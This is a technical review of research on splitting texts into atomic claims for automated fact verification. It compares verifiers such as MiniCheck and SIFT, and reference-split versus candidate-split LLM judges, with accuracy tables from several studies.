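Hu and colleagues split texts with the prompts from VeriScore, WiCE and FActScore, all run on GPT-4o-mini. They combined the verifier's scores for the claims into one verdict using the harmonic mean, which is less sensitive to a single mistaken rejection than a rule that every claim must pass. The table gives balanced accuracy in percent, which is the average of accuracy on supported texts and accuracy on unsupported ones, so guessing would score 50.

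| Texts | Verifier | Not split | VeriScore | WiCE | FActScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia sentences | AlignScore | 54.8 | 52.2 | 56.3 | 56.9 |
| Wikipedia sentences | MiniCheck | 80.0 | 74.7 | 76.8 | 71.1 |
| ChatGPT answers | MiniCheck | 56.8 | 59.0 | 58.8 | 56.3 |
| ChatGPT answers | GPT-4o-mini | 65.3 | 67.3 | 64.4 | 57.9 |

On the Wikipedia sentences, splitting mostly helped AlignScore, the weaker verifier, and always hurt MiniCheck. Hu and colleagues conclude that weak verifiers benefit more. The results for ChatGPT's answers fit that conclusion less well, because VeriScore's prompt helped both verifiers by about two points. No prompt raised accuracy by more than 2.2 points, but FActScore's lowered it by as much as 8.9.

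Much of that loss came from poor splits. FActScore's prompt tended to produce repetitive or ambiguous fragments, while VeriScore's tended to leave out context. When Hu and colleagues had a language model look for such errors and revise the claims, FActScore's result with GPT-4o-mini on ChatGPT's answers rose from 57.9 to 67.0, slightly above the result without splitting. On a set of political claims, the same revision raised the result by only half a point.

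Tang, Laban and Durrett (2024) found that their verifier, MiniCheck, didn't need sentences to be split into claims. They trained it to judge whole sentences against a document. To create training examples, they split a sentence into facts and had GPT-4 write a document that supported all of them. They then had GPT-4 write versions of the document that lacked information needed for one fact, so the sentence as a whole was no longer supported. The verifier therefore learned to detect a single unsupported fact without receiving the facts separately.

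Tang and colleagues ran their tests on ten data sets, mostly of sentences written by language models. They split each sentence into facts, typically two to four, and required every fact to pass. This lowered the balanced accuracy of the best MiniCheck model from 74.7% to 73.3%. GPT-4's rose from 75.3% to 75.6%, but its cost roughly doubled, from $107 to $212. The accuracy of six other trained verifiers changed by between −3.3 and +1.2 points. They advise against splitting until it brings a clear gain in accuracy. Their tests used single sentences, so they provide little evidence about long answers.

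More recent results suggest that splitting can make a cheap verifier good enough to replace an expensive one. *PremiseCheck* (2026) checks comments in peer reviews against the paper under review. On reviews of language-processing papers, splitting the comments allowed a cheap specialised verifier to match GPT-5.5 judging each comment whole. Using GPT-5.5 to check the same pieces was no more accurate, and the whole process then cost 3.1 times as much as having GPT-5.5 judge whole comments. Weaker splitters lowered the result by 2 to 6 points.

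### Longer texts

Splitting can help more when a text contains many statements. To test this, Hu and colleagues combined sentences from answers by Bing Chat, Microsoft's chatbot, into 3,000 texts of one to nine sentences. GPT-4o then divided each text into a fixed number of claims.

For single sentences, splitting only lowered F1, from 0.94 without splitting to 0.85 with nine claims. For texts of nine sentences, F1 rose from 0.62 without splitting to 0.73 with six claims, then fell back to 0.62 with nine. At every length, the best result came from a split with no more claims than sentences. FActScore's claims are much smaller, usually several to a sentence. An evaluator who needs only a verdict on a long text may therefore get most of the benefit by splitting it into sentences.

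A second test gives weaker support. Hu and colleagues lengthened the Wikipedia sentences by adding the preceding sentences, and splitting then improved MiniCheck's balanced accuracy by 0.1 to 1.0 points instead of lowering it. But they kept the original labels without checking whether the evidence supported the added sentences. Accuracy without splitting was also only 55.5%, close to guessing, so splitting had little room to lower it.

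### Matching the claims to the verifier

If the best claim size depends on the verifier, an evaluator could adjust the splitter to suit it. Lu, Ziems and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Optimizing Decomposition for Optimal Claim Verification*. They merged human-checked claims from the FActScore study into larger ones holding two, four, eight or 16 facts, then measured the verifier's confidence at each size:

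confidence = |P(True) − P(False)|.

With retrieved passages as evidence, Llama 3 8B's confidence was highest for claims with one fact, and Inst-LLaMA's for claims with two. Inst-LLaMA is one of FActScore's original verifiers, so FActScore's splitter is meant to produce claims smaller than the size at which this verifier is most confident. A trained T5 model's confidence peaked at four facts, but the peak means little because confidence varied by only about 0.002 across all sizes.

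Lu and colleagues then trained a small network to decide repeatedly whether to split a claim in two. They rewarded the network when the verifier became more confident. It raised accuracy by an average of 12 points over four fixed prompts on PerplexityAI's claims with two or four facts.

On ChatGPT's claims, confidence rose without a matching gain in accuracy. The paper calls the accuracy gain negligible, but its results include large losses. For four-fact claims checked against retrieved passages, the learned splitter reached 65% accuracy, while the fixed prompts reached 81% to 89%.

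A likely explanation is that the learned splitter led the verifier to accept more claims. A four-fact claim is true only if all four facts are, and most of ChatGPT's four-fact claims seem to contain an error. Several of the fixed methods have the same 83.5% accuracy on them, which is probably what a verifier would get by rejecting everything. Accepting more claims would then raise accuracy on PerplexityAI's, which are mostly true, and lower it on ChatGPT's. Using confidence as a reward requires no human labels, but a verifier can become more confident in wrong verdicts.

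A verifier may also accept a larger claim when the evidence covers only some of its parts. Magomere and colleagues repeatedly found this error when they examined their system's mistakes.

### Checking the pieces against the full claim

The pieces of a claim can also each match the evidence when the whole claim does not. Suppose a text claims that Günter Grass won the Nobel Prize in Literature in 1998. The evidence includes one passage about Grass winning the prize and another about José Saramago winning it in 1998. A verifier that looks for the person, the prize and the year separately finds all three.

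In *The Warrant Gap*, Dey and Collomosse (2026) had small open models split claims into who, what, when, where, why and how, and find a quotation in the evidence for each part. On FEVER, a set of short claims to check against Wikipedia, this lowered Gemma 2 9B's accuracy to 61.1%, from 88.7% when it judged each claim whole.

Their remedy, SIFT, keeps the parts and quotations but adds a final step in which the model rereads the full claim, checks whether a quotation supports or contradicts all of it, and revises the verdict if necessary. Gemma's accuracy on FEVER rose to 78.7%. Across the ten combinations of model and data set in which the original splitting had lowered accuracy, SIFT recovered 53% of the loss. DnDScore, described earlier, also gives the verifier more context, but it still judges only the small claim.

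The fixed list of questions caused most of the loss on FEVER. When Dey and Collomosse used ordinary atomic claims instead, Gemma scored 93.3%, better than when it judged the claims whole. Across two models and four data sets, atomic claims did better than whole claims in four cases and worse in four, with differences between −5.3 and +4.6 points. The 27.6-point loss therefore shows the risk of forcing short claims into a form that doesn't suit them, but gives little evidence about FActScore's kind of splitting.

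*The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification* (2026) reports that splitting a claim improved results only when each piece came with evidence selected for it. When every piece came with the same evidence as the whole claim, splitting didn't improve results on two of the data sets and could lower accuracy. This may help explain why splitting made so little difference in the MiniCheck tests, which used the same document for every fact. Tang and colleagues note that splitting may still be necessary to find evidence, even if it isn't necessary to judge it.

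### Splitting the answer or the reference

The comparisons so far split only the text under test. Zhang (2026), in *Atomic and Holistic LLM Judges for Reference-Grounded Support Labels*, also tested splitting the reference. The judge receives a question, a reference answer and a candidate answer, and labels the candidate "supported", "partially supported" or "unsupported". A correct answer that omits part of the reference counts as partially supported. Zhang compared four prompts, each of which needs only one call to the model:

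- Split the candidate into claims and check each against the reference.
- Judge the candidate as a whole, using a rubric that covers correctness, completeness and unsupported detail.
- Split the reference into claims and check whether the candidate covers each one.
- Split both texts and check in both directions.

Zhang took 200 questions from each of three data sets, TruthfulQA, ASQA and QAMPARI, and paired each question with two candidate answers, for 400 rows per data set. One candidate was always an exact copy of the reference answer, labelled "supported". For TruthfulQA, the other was a wrong answer, usually a common misconception, labelled "unsupported". ASQA contains ambiguous questions that need several short answers, and QAMPARI contains questions whose answer is a list. For these two, a program made the other candidate by keeping only the first half of the short answers or the list,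 and labelled it "partially supported".

The table shows how often the judges' labels matched Zhang's, in percent.

| Data set | Judge | Candidate split | Whole-text rubric | Reference split | Both split |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.5 | 97.0 | 98.5 | 98.0 |
| TruthfulQA | GPT-4.1 | 97.8 | 96.8 | 97.3 | 98.0 |
| TruthfulQA | Gemini Flash Lite | 96.3 | 93.0 | 95.5 | 96.8 |
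| ASQA | Claude Opus 4.6 | 77.8 | 85.0 | 97.5 | 90.0 |
| ASQA | GPT-4.1 | 56.5 | 72.0 | 93.3 | 80.3 |
| ASQA | Gemini Flash Lite | 55.0 | 69.8 | 86.8 | 75.5 |
| QAMPARI | Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.5 | 99.3 | 99.5 | 98.3 |
| QAMPARI | GPT-4.1 | 92.8 | 99.8 | 99.5 | 98.8 |
| QAMPARI | Gemini Flash Lite | 95.3 | 99.3 | 99.8 | 99.3 |

On ASQA, splitting the candidate was 7 to 16 points less accurate than using the rubric, while splitting the reference was 12.5 to 21 points more accurate. These overall figures understate the difference because half of the rows are exact copies, which every design nearly always accepted. GPT-4.1 identified only 16% of the incomplete answers when it split the candidate, compared with 46.5% when it used the rubric and 87% when it split the reference.

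One ASQA question asks when construction of the Sydney Harbour Bridge began. The reference answer gives 28 July 1923 for the bridge and 26 October 1928 for its arch, but the candidate answer gives only the first date. When Opus 4.6 split the candidate into claims, it labelled the answer "supported" because the one date given was right. Splitting the reference instead added the arch date to the claims to look for, and Opus then labelled the same answer "partially supported".

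For misconceptions, the error is in the candidate itself. One TruthfulQA question asks which side of the road you have to drive on. The reference answer is that it depends on the country, but the candidate says you have to drive on the right. Opus correctly labelled this "unsupported" when it split the candidate, but only "partially supported" under the rubric. A fourth judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, was tested with just these two designs and also did better on TruthfulQA when it split the candidate (97.5% against 94.5%). The gain from splitting was statistically significant for Sonnet and Gemini, but not for Opus or GPT-4.1.

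Splitting both texts did not combine the strengths of the two directions. On ASQA, it was less accurate than splitting the reference alone and used 71% to 74% more tokens than the rubric, while splitting the reference alone used 28% to 29% more.

#### How far the results carry over

The prompts differed in more than what they split. For instance, the rubric mentioned completeness, while the main prompt for splitting the candidate did not. Zhang therefore tested a version of the splitting prompt that did mention completeness, using 50 ASQA rows. Opus scored 78% with that prompt and 88% to 94% with three versions of the rubric, so the wording alone probably doesn't explain the gap.

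The labels are a larger concern. On ASQA and QAMPARI, the program labels an answer as flawed because it lacks half of the reference, even if the missing half hardly matters. Splitting the reference tests for almost exactly this flaw. The prompt for that design also doesn't tell the judge to check anything the candidate adds, and none of the rows has a complete answer with a false detail added, so a judge could miss such details without losing any points.

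Zhang also labelled 60 rows by hand and disagreed with the program on nine, all from ASQA. In each case, the program's label was "partially supported" and Zhang's was "supported". One question asks when the states ratified the Thirteenth Amendment to the US Constitution, and the candidate gives the correct date. The reference also covers the amendment's earlier passage, which the question doesn't ask about.

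| Judge | Program's labels: candidate / rubric / reference | Zhang's labels: candidate / rubric / reference |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 53 / 55 / 59 | 54 / 52 / 50 |
| GPT-4.1 | 49 / 50 / 56 | 54 / 53 / 51 |
| Gemini Flash Lite | 48 / 50 / 55 | 55 / 53 / 52 |

The figures are the number of correct verdicts out of 60 for three of the designs. Under Zhang's labels, the order reverses for every judge. Splitting the candidate and using the rubric differ by only one or two rows, and the labels were chosen by one person who may have seen the judges' verdicts. Still, the reversal makes sense, because a judge that looks for omissions will reject answers that a more lenient reader accepts.

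Another test used 100 answers that Opus and Sonnet had written to ASQA questions. Zhang labelled each full answer "supported" and a shortened copy "partially supported". The rubric again agreed with the labels more often than splitting the candidate did. Splitting the reference led the judges to accept only 19% to 36% of the full answers. Nobody had checked that those answers were complete, and 25 of the "shortened" copies had lost nothing, so this test can't settle which design is best for ordinary answers.

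### A verdict or a list of errors

A whole-text verdict doesn't show an editor which sentence to correct. Tang and colleagues acknowledge this weakness in MiniCheck and suggest splitting a sentence to find the faulty part, even though splitting doesn't reliably improve the verdict.

Judging claim by claim can also make small errors easier to catch. Oukelmoun and colleagues compared HallDetect, which splits each news summary into claims, with the same entailment model judging the summary whole. The whole-text check caught 52% of the unfaithful summaries, far fewer than HallDetect, but it raised fewer false alarms, and 83% of the summaries it flagged were unfaithful. HallDetect also divides the source document into passages of several sizes and flags a summary for a single bad claim, so splitting the summary may not explain its higher detection rate.

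Someone who has to check the evidence may accept less accurate verdicts if the quoted evidence is better. Dey and Collomosse report that Llama 3.1 8B was right 67.4% of the time when it judged claims whole, on a set of claims about events. But when it labelled a claim "supported", the evidence it cited entailed the claim in only 29.7% of cases, as measured by an entailment model. With SIFT, that share rose to 68.1%, while accuracy fell to 53.8%.

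The extra computation needed to list claims varies widely. In Zhang's single-call design, splitting the candidate used slightly fewer tokens than the rubric on TruthfulQA and 16% to 19% more on ASQA. VeriFastScore, as described in *ElementCheck*, uses a trained Llama 3.1 8B to extract and check all of a text's claims in roughly one pass. Zhang scored only the final labels, so the accuracy of the claim lists in that study is unknown. It is also unclear how much such lists help users. *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification* leaves to future work whether explanations for each claim help journalists find missing evidence or just give them more to read.
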